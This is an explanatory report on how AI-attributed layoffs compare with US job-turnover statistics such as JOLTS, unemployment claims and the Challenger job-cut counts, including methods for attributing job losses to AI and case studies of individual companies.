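# Measuring AI-driven layoffs against total US job turnover, and whether they show in national employment data

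## How US statistics count jobs, hires and layoffs

US employers cited artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for 28% of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to the monthly report of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In federal statistics, however, layoffs and discharges equalled 1.0% of payroll employment in October 2026, the latest month available. Irwin (2026), in *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields*, described that rate as near historic lows.

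Both percentages can be right. The 28% is a share of announced cuts, so it doesn't show how many cuts employers announced. The 1.0% is layoffs for any reason as a share of all payroll jobs. Comparing the two requires a common unit, but official statistics use several. Some count jobs, some count people, and others count departures, applications for benefits or reductions in employment at individual workplaces.

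### Stocks and flows

Employment is a stock, the number of jobs at a given moment. Hires and separations (departures from a payroll for any reason) are flows, counted over a period such as a month. The change in employment is hires minus separations, so employment can barely change even when both flows are very large.

Suppose a town has 100,000 jobs at three workplaces, and in one month the following happens:

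| Workplace | Jobs at the start | Hires | Separations | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 40,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 | +400 |
| Warehouse | 40,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Insurance office | 20,000 | 400 | 800 | −400 |
| Town | 100,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 0 |

The town still has 100,000 jobs at the end, although 3,400 people started a job and 3,400 left one in between. These flows are realistic, since US employers' hires in an ordinary month equal about 3.4% of employment.

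According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), there were 5,054,000 hires and 5,072,000 separations in the US in July 2026. The difference was 18,000, less than half a percent of either total. Professional and business services, the group of industries that includes law firms, consultancies and computer services, had 900,000 hires and 901,000 separations. A month earlier, the same industries had 1,088,000 hires and 1,021,000 separations, a net gain of 67,000 jobs. Growth stopped in July because hires fell by 188,000, while separations fell by only 120,000. Someone who saw only the net figures could mistake this slowdown in hiring for a wave of layoffs.

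### The official sources

The payroll survey (the Current Employment Statistics survey) supplies the headline number of jobs gained or lost each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and it usually publishes the total early in the following month. The survey counts jobs rather than people, so a nurse with posts at two hospitals counts twice. It excludes self-employed people. People on paid leave or still receiving regular severance pay count as employed, so a layoff can show up in the data well after the employee's last day at work. The bureau revises each month's first estimate as late replies arrive.

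For the household survey, or Current Population Survey, Census Bureau interviewers ask the members of about 60,000 households whether they worked in a particular week of the month and, if not, whether they have been looking for work. The survey produces the unemployment rate, which is normally released on the same morning as the payroll figure. It counts a person with two jobs once and includes the self-employed. A worker who loses a job and finds another before the next interview is never counted as unemployed. Someone who gives up looking isn't either, because the survey classes that person as outside the labor force.

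Unlike those two surveys, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) estimates layoffs across all employers, using a sample of about 21,000 business and government establishments. An establishment is a single workplace, so a retail chain has many. Each one reports how many openings it had on the last business day of the month and how many hires and separations it had during the month. Results come out about a month after the month ends. The October figures, for example, came out on December 1.

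JOLTS sorts separations into three categories, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as follows:

- Quits are departures that the employee chose, apart from retirements and transfers.
- Layoffs and discharges are involuntary separations that the employer started.
- Other separations take in retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to another location of the same firm.

The middle category matters most for AI, and it is much broader than the everyday meaning of "layoff". It includes downsizing, plant closings, firings for cause, suspensions from pay that last more than seven days, and the end of seasonal jobs, even when the employer expects to rehire the same worker next year. A lifeguard whose job ends in September and a cashier fired for stealing both count toward the 1.0%. Early retirements count as other separations, so a company that shrinks through them does not add to the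 layoff figure. Contractors and agency staff are counted by the employer whose payroll they are on. If a bank ends its contract with an outside call center, the bank reports no layoffs, and the call center reports them only if it lets people go.

JOLTS also defines hires broadly, including seasonal workers, people recalled after a layoff of more than seven days, and transfers from another location. Someone who starts and leaves within the same month counts as both a hire and a separation. The totals therefore count events, and one person can be counted several times in a year.

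JOLTS also depends partly on the payroll survey. The bureau scales the JOLTS sample each month to match payroll employment, then adjusts hires and separations so that the difference between them stays close to the payroll survey's net change, because the two had diverged over time. When the surveys agree on net job growth, it is mostly because of these adjustments. JOLTS adds the number of hires and separations and the split between quits and layoffs. Some of those hires and separations are estimated with a model, because new businesses take about a year to appear on the list from which the bureau draws its sample.

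Weekly claims for unemployment insurance are the fastest official source. State agencies count all applications for benefits rather than a sample, and the Department of Labor normally publishes the national total on the Thursday after the week ends. Many people who lose a job never apply because they do not qualify, find work quickly, or choose not to, so claims are only a proxy for layoffs and run well below the JOLTS count.

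The bureau builds Business Employment Dynamics from the records that employers file for unemployment insurance taxes, which cover nearly all private workplaces. It measures how much each establishment's employment changed from the end of one quarter to the end of the next. Gross job gains are the sum of the increases at establishments that grew or opened, and gross job losses are the sum of the declines at establishments that shrank or closed. These figures are the slowest to appear, coming out more than half a year after the quarter ends, so they cannot yet cover the autumn of 2026.

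None of these regular series records whether technology caused a job loss. Employers report layoffs on the JOLTS form, but it has no category for the reason. The household survey asks unemployed people how they came to be out of work, and the answers separate those who lost a job from those who quit or have just started looking, but they don't identify AI as a cause. State claims offices check whether applicants qualify for benefits. The payroll survey and Business Employment Dynamics provide head counts. Any estimate of AI's share has to get the cause from another source, which is why employers' own announcements get so much attention.

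### Worker flows, job flows and churn

Hires and separations are worker flows, which count people joining and leaving payrolls. Gross job gains and losses are job flows, which measure changes in the number of positions at each workplace, regardless of who fills them. People often use the two interchangeably, which is a serious mistake when measuring AI's effects, because employers can refill a position after a layoff or eliminate one without laying anyone off.

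The insurance office in the example ended the month 400 jobs smaller. If all 800 people who left had quit, and the company had replaced only half of them because software now handles the rest of the work, there would be 400 gross job losses and no layoffs. If the warehouse laid off 300 packers and hired 300 technicians to look after its new machines, there would be 300 layoffs and no gross job losses. Technology changed the workforce in both cases, but the layoff total would omit the first change and gross job losses would omit the second. Neither total is a subset of the other, so dividing AI layoffs by gross job losses does not give the share of those losses caused by AI.

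The word "churn" causes trouble for a related reason. In the broad sense it means the gross movement of workers into and out of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it roughly this way, as a name for the rates of hires and separations. Labor economists often mean something narrower: the worker flows that remain after subtracting those needed to create and destroy jobs. For a workplace with *H* hires and *S* separations,

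churn = (*H* + *S*) − |*H* − *S*|

which works out to twice the smaller of the two numbers. The hospital's churn is 2,400, the warehouse's is 2,800 and the insurance office's is 800, which makes 6,000 for the town. Total worker flows were 6,800. Only 800 of those movements, in other words, went into shifting 400 jobs from insurance to health care, and the rest was people changing places in jobs that carried on existing.

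The subtraction has to be done separately for each workplace. Applying the same formula to the town's totals gives 6,800, because the hospital's growth offsets the insurance office's decline, leaving total hires equal to total separations. National JOLTS totals have the same problem. Subtracting the published gross job gains and losses from them does not fix it, because those figures are quarterly and cover only the private sector, while JOLTS is monthly and includes government. The broad sense is the practical one for most comparisons with layoffs, as long as it is clear whether the calculation uses hires, separations or both.

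### The labor market in late 2026

The October JOLTS figures show few layoffs and only moderate hiring. Most of the numbers below are from webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026), a news-agency summary of the federal release. The more exact layoff count is from Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, and the quit and layoff rates are from Irwin.

| October 2026 | Number | Share of employment |
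|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.4 million | 3.4% |
| Total separations | 5.2 million | 3.3% |
| Quits | 3.3 million | 2.1% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.57 million | 1.0% |

Quits outnumber layoffs by about two to one, so most people who leave a job do so by choice. Layoffs were 324,000 lower than in October 2025, a drop of about a sixth, while quits were 320,000 higher. If AI were causing large numbers of layoffs across the economy, layoffs would have risen and quits would have fallen.

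Layoffs and discharges in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and film, rose by 25,000 in October. That is a large rise for a sector that had only 70,000 total separations in July, but it is very small compared with the national total of 1.57 million layoffs and discharges. Samples for single industries are also small, and one month's jump may not last. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that Irwin counts among those most vulnerable to displacement by AI.

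Jobless claims, like JOLTS, show that layoffs are low. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported that claims fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the lowest since May 1969. They had been around 200,000 a week since mid-September. Seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving, so the four-week average of 194,000 is a safer number than the record low, and it is still very low for a labor force far larger than that of 1969. JOLTS layoffs and discharges averaged about 350,000 a week in October, so weekly claims equal somewhat more than half that number.

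Jobs can be hard to find even when layoffs are low. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe a "low-hire, low-fire" market and expect it to last another year before AI displacement has a larger effect. Employers made 5.365 million hires in October, 104,000 fewer than in September, according to *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

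The November jobs report is newer and harder to interpret. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, but the unemployment rate dropped from 4.1% to 4.0%. The two figures come from different surveys. The household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, found that the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000 in the month, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Earlier payroll gains were also revised down, September's from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the bureau's data.

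A loss of 6,000 jobs out of roughly 160 million on payrolls is far too small to distinguish from sampling error. Even a larger fall would not have an obvious cause. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, dismissed the payroll decline because he thinks employers are running out of idle people to hire. The labor force shrank by a million over the year, which gives his view some support, but that view is hard to reconcile with a hiring rate that has stayed low while some young and unemployed people struggle to find work. The net change in payrolls cannot show which explanation is right, because either a shortage of workers or a shortage of jobs can bring it to zero.

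## Deciding what counts as a job lost to AI

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 employees, a tenth of its staff. It also decided not to fill 6,000 open jobs, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Two days before the layoffs, it told another 7,000 employees that they were moving to AI-related jobs, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

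The number of jobs Meta lost to AI depends on which of three reasonable definitions is used. It is 14,000 if unfilled posts count and 8,000 if only layoffs do. It could be zero if a job counts only once AI is doing the work, because Meta's memo described the cuts as a way to run more efficiently and pay for other investments.

### Types of AI-related job loss

The least disputed losses are jobs whose tasks an AI system already performs. Salesforce, a business software company, uses its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to answer customers' questions. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that the chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. According to Salesforce, the software now resolves 63% of customers' questions, with satisfaction scores roughly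 the same as for human agents. These figures are better evidence than most companies offer because they measure the work itself. But the company attributes the decline in staff to attrition and to moving people into other jobs, so 4,000 is not the number of people laid off.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave weaker evidence when it cut more than 1,100 jobs. Its founders, Prince and Zatlyn, told staff in *Building for the future* that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months, but heavier use doesn't show whose work the AI took over. Prince was more specific in a post that The Stack quoted. He described back-office roles that AI had "made a lot more streamlined" and said the layoffs affected very few engineers.

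Other employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. When Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, laid off 14% of its staff, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company would become an "intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it". The employees lost their jobs whether or not that plan succeeds, so their layoffs belong in a count of jobs lost to AI. But such layoffs are poor evidence of what AI can do, and some are later reversed. Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank have reversed AI-driven cuts and rehired staff, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026). Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and was hiring people again within a year. A count made on the day layoffs are announced will miss any later rehiring.

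Companies also cut payroll to pay for AI. Meta wanted its job cuts to offset investments that were largely heavy spending on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). The software maker Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs to "self-fund" investment in AI and enterprise sales (Atlassian, 2026). Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described this pattern in April 2026, when employers named AI for 21,490 of the 83,387 job cuts they announced. He said in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

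Challenger's remark is a good reason to include these cuts, since many of the jobs would probably still exist if the company weren't buying AI. But any expensive project can have the same effect. If a retailer laid off office staff to pay for new warehouses, that wouldn't mean the warehouses were doing the staff's work. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told CBS News that he was "not entirely sure" technology was replacing workers in the recent layoffs, which came while AI investment was growing very rapidly. It seems best to count these jobs but report them separately, because a company that stopped spending heavily on AI could afford to restore them but would have little reason to restore jobs that AI now does.

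Posts left unfilled, like the 6,000 at Meta, involve no layoff, though they can lower the counts of openings and hires in JOLTS. Leaving a post unfilled shrinks the workforce if an employee had recently left it, but only slows growth if the post was a planned addition. The U.S. House of Representatives bill *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would make public companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their jobs every quarter. It covers only posts that someone occupied during the previous quarter, so planned additions would not count.

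Counting layoffs but not unfilled posts can miss most of the jobs lost to AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. When AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, 12.2 fewer people had jobs, 7.2 because of layoffs and 5.0 because of reduced hiring. When AI cost the same as a human, employers laid off nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points when AI was cheaper. These results are not forecasts, but counting only layoffs would have shown no job losses in the simulated case where unemployment rose most.

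Finally, an employer can lose customers to AI products without using AI itself. Chegg, which sells study help to students, cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, after students turned to AI tools and Google sent it fewer visitors (Fortune, 2025). Business Insider is cutting about a quarter of its staff as AI answers reduce its traffic from search engines, according to *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that adopts AI early can also take business from a rival, which may see only that its sales are falling. *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (FAI, 2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives such losses as one reason not to add up layoff announcements.

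The House bill covers layoffs "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the functions the employees performed, so it would probably miss layoffs caused by lost customers and payroll cuts made to fund AI. Because the bill doesn't define "substantially", companies could comply fully and still produce totals that are hard to compare.

### The counterfactual definition

A causal definition handles all these cases with one comparison:

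jobs lost because of AI = job losses that occurred − job losses that would have occurred without AI

The last term, the counterfactual, is what would have happened without AI. If a company cut 1,000 jobs this year and would have cut 800 without AI, AI caused 200 of the losses, whether the company blamed AI for all 1,000 or for none. The result can be negative if AI kept a struggling company in business and so prevented more job losses than it caused.

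Analysts cannot observe how many jobs would exist without AI, so they have to estimate it, and first they have to define "without AI". If only Chegg had no AI, its students would still have left, so the number of jobs lost because of AI would be close to zero. If nobody had AI, most of the 388 jobs Chegg cut might have survived. The narrower comparison measures the effect of an employer's decision to adopt AI. The broader one is right for national employment because it includes the effects companies have on each other.

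The broader comparison also includes losses that no employer would think to blame on AI. Labor economist Guy Berger's *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) lists two causes of such losses: uncertainty about AI, and a shift of economic activity from industries that need many workers to industries that need a lot of capital. A manufacturer that can't raise money because investors prefer data centers might lay people off without ever having considered using AI.

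The estimated effect also depends on the dates chosen. A baseline with no AI after 2022 gives a larger effect than one in which companies kept the AI they had in 2025 but got nothing better. The length of the period can also change the result. If AI eliminates a job in March that the employer would have cut in October anyway, the loss counts in a comparison made in June but not in one made in December.

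### Gross and net losses

AI also creates jobs. The gross loss is the number of jobs that AI eliminates, and the net loss is that number minus the jobs that exist because of AI. (The federal figure for gross job losses is different, because it covers every cause.)

Salesforce's support team lost about 4,000 positions, but the company says it is adding thousands in sales and professional services. The net effect of AI there might therefore be a small loss or even a gain, depending on how many of the new positions result from AI rather than ordinary growth. Meta reassigned 7,000 people. If their old positions disappeared, a count of positions would show 7,000 lost and 7,000 created, but a count of people leaving the company would include none of them.

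Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated in April that, across the US economy over the previous year, AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by substituting for workers and added about 9,000 a month by making other workers more productive, for a net loss of about 16,000 a month (Fortune, 2026). Higher productivity can add jobs if it makes a product so much cheaper that demand grows faster than output per worker. By June, Goldman's net figure was about 11,000, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*. The true net loss is probably smaller than the April estimate, because Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) acknowledges that the calculation doesn't fully capture hiring to build data centers or the extra demand from higher incomes. Goldman's figures estimate AI's effect on payroll growth and don't count layoffs.

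A net figure also depends on which companies it covers. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points to evidence that employment at companies grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted business AI tools. But growing companies may be more likely to buy such tools. Even if AI caused all of the growth, some of it could have come from taking business from rivals that then cut staff, so total employment in the industry could still fall.

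Some "net" figures count companies rather than jobs. S&P Global reported a worldwide net impact of −5 points for the past year, which is the percentage of survey respondents with more employees because of AI minus the percentage with fewer. A company that lost five jobs affects the result as much as one that lost 5,000, so the −5 does not mean that employment fell by 5%.

Net loss is the better measure for questions about total employment, but gross loss is better for estimating how many people may need benefits or retraining, because an insurance clerk who loses a job gains nothing from an opening for an electrician at a data center. Berger expects significant gross disruption even if the net effect on employment is small.

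### When AI is one of several causes

Atlassian gave several reasons for its 1,600 job cuts, including AI investment, profitability and a faster organization. In the chemical industry, AI was the reason employers cited most for cuts in early 2026, but Challenger said that foreign competition also played a part. Assigning each cause a share of the cuts works only if its effect doesn't depend on the other causes.

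Suppose a company's sales fall in the same year that it adopts AI. Falling sales alone would lead it to cut 60 jobs, and AI alone would lead it to cut 50. With both, it cuts 90, not 110. The simplest explanation is that the company would have cut 20 of those jobs for either reason alone. These might be the jobs of order clerks who have fewer orders to process and whose work the software can do.

Without AI, the company would still have cut 60 jobs, so the counterfactual method attributes 30 of the 90 losses to AI. This method suits the question of how much AI added to the layoffs that actually took place. Its weakness is that it attributes none of the 20 clerks' job losses to AI, although AI would have eliminated those jobs even if sales had not fallen. It does not attribute them to falling sales either. Without the fall in sales, the company would still have cut 50 jobs, so the method attributes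 40 losses to sales, and the two counts add up to only 70 of the 90.

The "AI alone" answer is 50 jobs. That figure suits a forecast of what the same technology would do at a similar company with steady sales. It is too high as a count of the jobs this company lost to AI, because it assumes sales never fell. Adding the 60 jobs that the fall in sales alone would have eliminated gives 110, but the company lost only 90.

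A third method takes the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Jobs assigned to AI | Jobs assigned to falling sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fall, then AI arrives | 30 | 60 |
| AI arrives, then sales fall | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 50 |

The average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. Here it splits the 20 overlapping jobs equally. It suits a breakdown of layoffs by cause because the parts always add up to the total and the order of the causes doesn't matter. But removing AI wouldn't have saved 40 jobs. The figure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. If the fall in sales were really two causes, a tariff and a lost contract, and either one alone would have eliminated the 20 jobs, AI's share of the overlap would drop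 from a half to a third. Its total would fall from 40 to about 37, even though nothing about the AI had changed.

AI's share of the same 90 cuts is 33%, 44% or 56%, depending on the question. The counterfactual answer isn't always the lowest. Managers might make full use of AI only when falling sales force them to find savings. If AI alone would cut 10 jobs, falling sales alone 20, and both together 50, then 30 of the 50 losses would not have happened without AI, three times the 10 that AI would cut alone.

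For comparison with national layoffs, the counterfactual answer is usually the right one, because other causes of job loss are also present. The remaining layoffs are those that would have happened without AI, even if AI contributed to some of them.

### What a published estimate should state

A reader can't compare two estimates without knowing the following about each:

- Whether it counts people laid off, positions eliminated or hires that didn't happen.
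- Which types of loss it includes. Payroll cuts that pay for AI and cuts based on what AI might do later should have their own lines.
- Which technologies count as AI, since companies often mention "AI and automation" together.
- What "without AI" means: whether one employer or the whole economy goes without it, and from what date.
- Whether the figure is gross or net and, if net, whether it covers a company, an industry or the country.
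- How it treats losses with more than one cause.
- The place and period. Cloudflare's 1,100 cuts and Chegg's 388 are worldwide totals, while JOLTS covers only jobs in the US.
- Whether the cuts have taken place, and whether the estimate subtracts people whom the employer later rehired.

For the company with falling sales, a usable statement might be: "AI eliminated 30 US positions in 2026, before subtracting any it created, compared with a year in which sales fell by the same amount but no company used AI."

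## How layoff trackers get their numbers

Employers rarely publish anything that precise. Most figures for AI job losses start instead with the monthly count of announced job cuts by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the source of the 28% figure for November 2026. Employers pay the Chicago firm to help the people they lay off. Its count goes back to 1989, and investors follow it closely. But employers don't have to report anything to the firm, and it doesn't explain important parts of its method.

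### How Challenger counts a job cut

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* gives some of the rules in notes under its tables, and readers can work out others from the figures.

The July report doesn't list the firm's sources or explain how it searches them. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that summarizes the count for traders, says the count is based on mass layoff data from state labor departments. It must also have other sources, because in July Challenger recorded 12 job cuts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, and discussed them using a union press release and a local news article. Twelve job cuts are far too few to require a layoff notice under federal law. Small cuts like these probably enter the count only when somebody publicizes them. CME Group warns that the count omits jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period, and that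 it doesn't separate layoffs from attrition.

Challenger counts a job cut in the month the employer announces it, regardless of when people leave. If a plan spans several years or gives a range, the firm "records the announced figure", according to a note under its monthly totals. All the cuts in a four-year plan can therefore count toward a single month. It is unclear from the note which number the firm uses for a range.

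Planned job cuts usually stay in Challenger's count even if the employer later drops the plan. The firm doesn't revise data it has already released, according to O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an older reference guide. It does fix some mistakes, and its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) included a correction to the previous month's report.

Challenger records each layoff under either its location or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. The report describes its total as cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which could include jobs abroad, and it gives no rule for excluding them. A worldwide layoff plan with no breakdown by country can be counted in the state where the company has its headquarters.

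The firm sorts cuts into 30 industries according to the employer's business. A programmer who loses a job at a hospital counts under health care, so the industry figures don't show which occupations are losing work.

The last step is to assign each job cut a reason. The July report lists 25 reasons, and their counts add up to exactly 33,429, the month's total, so each job is counted under only one reason. The report does describe AI as "cited in" job cuts, which could suggest that a cut can appear under several. It gives no rule for choosing when an employer names more than one reason. Atlassian, for example, gave several for its 1,600 cuts, so Challenger could count all of them under AI or none, and the published figure would look exact either way.

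The reasons also overlap. "Closing" and "voluntary severance/buyouts" describe how jobs end, not why. If a company shuts a call center because software now answers the calls, the job cuts could reasonably be counted under closing or AI. Employers announced 477,033 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, and Challenger put 92,178 of them under "restructuring" or "cost-cutting", labels that give very little information about the cause. Some of those cuts may have involved AI, so the one-reason rule can make the AI count too low as well as too high.

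### When a cut goes under AI

Challenger first listed AI as a reason for job cuts in its report for May 2023, with 3,900 cuts, about 4.9% of that month's total, according to Fox Business' *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says*. Earlier reports did not list AI, so they can't show whether employers were already cutting jobs because of it.

Challenger now divides its older label for other new technology, "technological update", in two. "Technological update (automation)" accounted for 1,353 cuts in the first seven months of 2026. "Technological update (possibly AI)" covers cuts where the employer names new technology as the main reason and alludes to AI without directly tying the cuts to it.

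Two cases from July show how Challenger decides whether to attribute job cuts to AI. Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger listed those cuts under AI. After adopting software from Datavant, Montefiore eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses in utilization review, who checked whether treatment was necessary. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using, and Challenger listed the cuts as "possibly AI".

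So the category depends on what the employer says. The 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore stay out of the AI count unless the hospital calls the software AI, even if it does everything the nurses did. Visa's cuts are counted even if AI never takes over the work.

Employers have changed how they talk about AI in layoffs, which affects the trend. Challenger classified 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" in 2025 and 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Andy Challenger said company messaging went "from hedging to aggressively citing it" over the same period. AI-attributed cuts rose 160% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to both years would reduce the increase to about 90%, assuming few cuts went into that category after July. A large part of the rise may therefore reflect a change in wording.

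### The AI count month by month

Challenger attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts employers announced that year. In the first eleven months of 2026, it attributed 142,393 to AI, or 21% of the 692,510 cuts announced.

The monthly totals below are mostly from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026*. The AI figures are from the firm's *Challenger Report May 2026*, *August Challenger Report* (2026) and July report, and from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) (March), CBS News (April), and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) (October and November). The June and September figures are differences between cumulative totals. The AI figures for January and February are estimates because the published January share is rounded.

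| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
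| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts can rise even when the number of cuts attributed to AI falls. Employers attributed half as many cuts to AI in July as in April, but AI's share was higher in July because they announced so few cuts of any kind. Changes in the total also affect comparisons between years. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, partly because 2025 included 293,753 cuts from the federal government's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE. The number of AI cuts rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, but AI's share more than quadrupled because the total fell.

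The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI swings widely because a few announcements are very large and most are small. Challenger tracked just under 400 job-cut plans in September 2025 and nearly 450 in October, according to its *Challenger Report October 2025*. That is an increase of about an eighth, but the number of jobs cut in those plans nearly tripled, from 54,064 to 153,074. Amazon alone announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Fortune (2025) reported. AI-attributed cuts came to 31,039 that month, according to Fortune, which is more than half of the total for all of 2025, compared with 142 in December.

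One company's layoffs can exceed Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts for a whole month. Oracle has cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of its increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), more than the AI count for any month of the year except April and May. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February. If Challenger attributed them all to AI, they made up most of that month's AI cuts. October's count of 1,265 probably means only that no large employer blamed AI that month.

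The swings also depend on the technology industry. In May, when the AI count peaked at 38,579, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons. The two figures don't cover exactly the same jobs, but the AI count could hardly have risen that high without cuts at technology companies.

For these reasons, a year-to-date or twelve-month total is much safer to use than a single month's figure. Challenger also doesn't adjust for the seasons, so comparing neighboring months can mislead. Since 1989, employers have announced an average of about 208,000 cuts in the first quarter and 176,000 in the third.

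### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

Most of November's jump in AI cuts probably came from one company, Procter & Gamble (P&G). Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that on November 19 the consumer goods maker said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, which are in manufacturing and logistics, by 2030 as it automates its supply chain. P&G named AI among its reasons. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) says P&G had earlier put its workforce in those areas at 52,000 people across 35 countries.

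Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned P&G's plan in its discussion of consumer products without giving the number of cuts it recorded, but its totals narrow the possibilities. In November it counted 16,807 cuts in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. The top of P&G's range, 30% of 52,000, is 15,600. If Challenger used that figure and assigned it to Ohio, the rest of the state had 190 cuts and the rest of the industry had about 1,200. Both remainders are believable. In July, for example, Challenger recorded no cuts in Ohio.

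The bottom of the range, 10,400, fits much less well. It would leave 5,390 cuts for Ohio's other employers in one month, when the whole state had only 8,547 in the first seven months of the year. The midpoint of 13,000 is harder to rule out, but Challenger most likely entered the maximum, a worldwide total for all the years to 2030, as November job cuts in Ohio.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas also seems to have attributed P&G's job cuts to AI. Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way" in November and that consumer product makers and insurers were now citing it, and P&G is the only consumer products company with enough cuts in that month's figures to fit his description. On those assumptions, P&G accounts for about three-quarters of the 20,992 AI cuts. Without P&G, employers attributed 5,392 of 59,721 cuts to AI, and the share drops from 28% to 9%.

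The 28% can still be accurate as a measure of what employers announced. But P&G's plan also covers contractors, and many of its cuts may never appear as layoffs in JOLTS because the jobs are in 35 countries and the company could shrink partly by attrition. The 15,600 job cuts come to about 320 a month worldwide if spread evenly to the end of 2030.

P&G also announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs worldwide over two years, according to the Ohio radio station WYSO (2025). The *Challenger Report June 2026* gives a consumer products total of 9,500 for June 2025, so Challenger may well have counted that plan in full too. P&G and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder then drove the industry's total of 10,057 in August 2026. It isn't clear whether any of the jobs in P&G's August announcement are also part of the November plan, so adding up the monthly figures could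 count the same job twice.

### Trackers that use other sources

Layoffs.fyi, a website that entrepreneur Roger Lee started in 2020, lists job cuts at technology companies and startups around the world, using news reports, company statements and tips. Unlike Challenger's monthly tables, it shows each company separately with a link to the source, so readers can check an entry or remove cuts outside the US. Its total leaves out cuts at companies that didn't disclose a number, and it can't represent the whole economy because it covers mainly one industry. It also doesn't sort cuts by cause.

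Sites such as LayoffTracker (2026) compile WARN notices from state agencies. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give workers 60 days' written notice of a large, permanent layoff. The law applies when a site closes and at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs, or when a site lays off 500 or more workers, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. The notice must include the site's address, the date of the first departures and the number of workers expected to lose their jobs.

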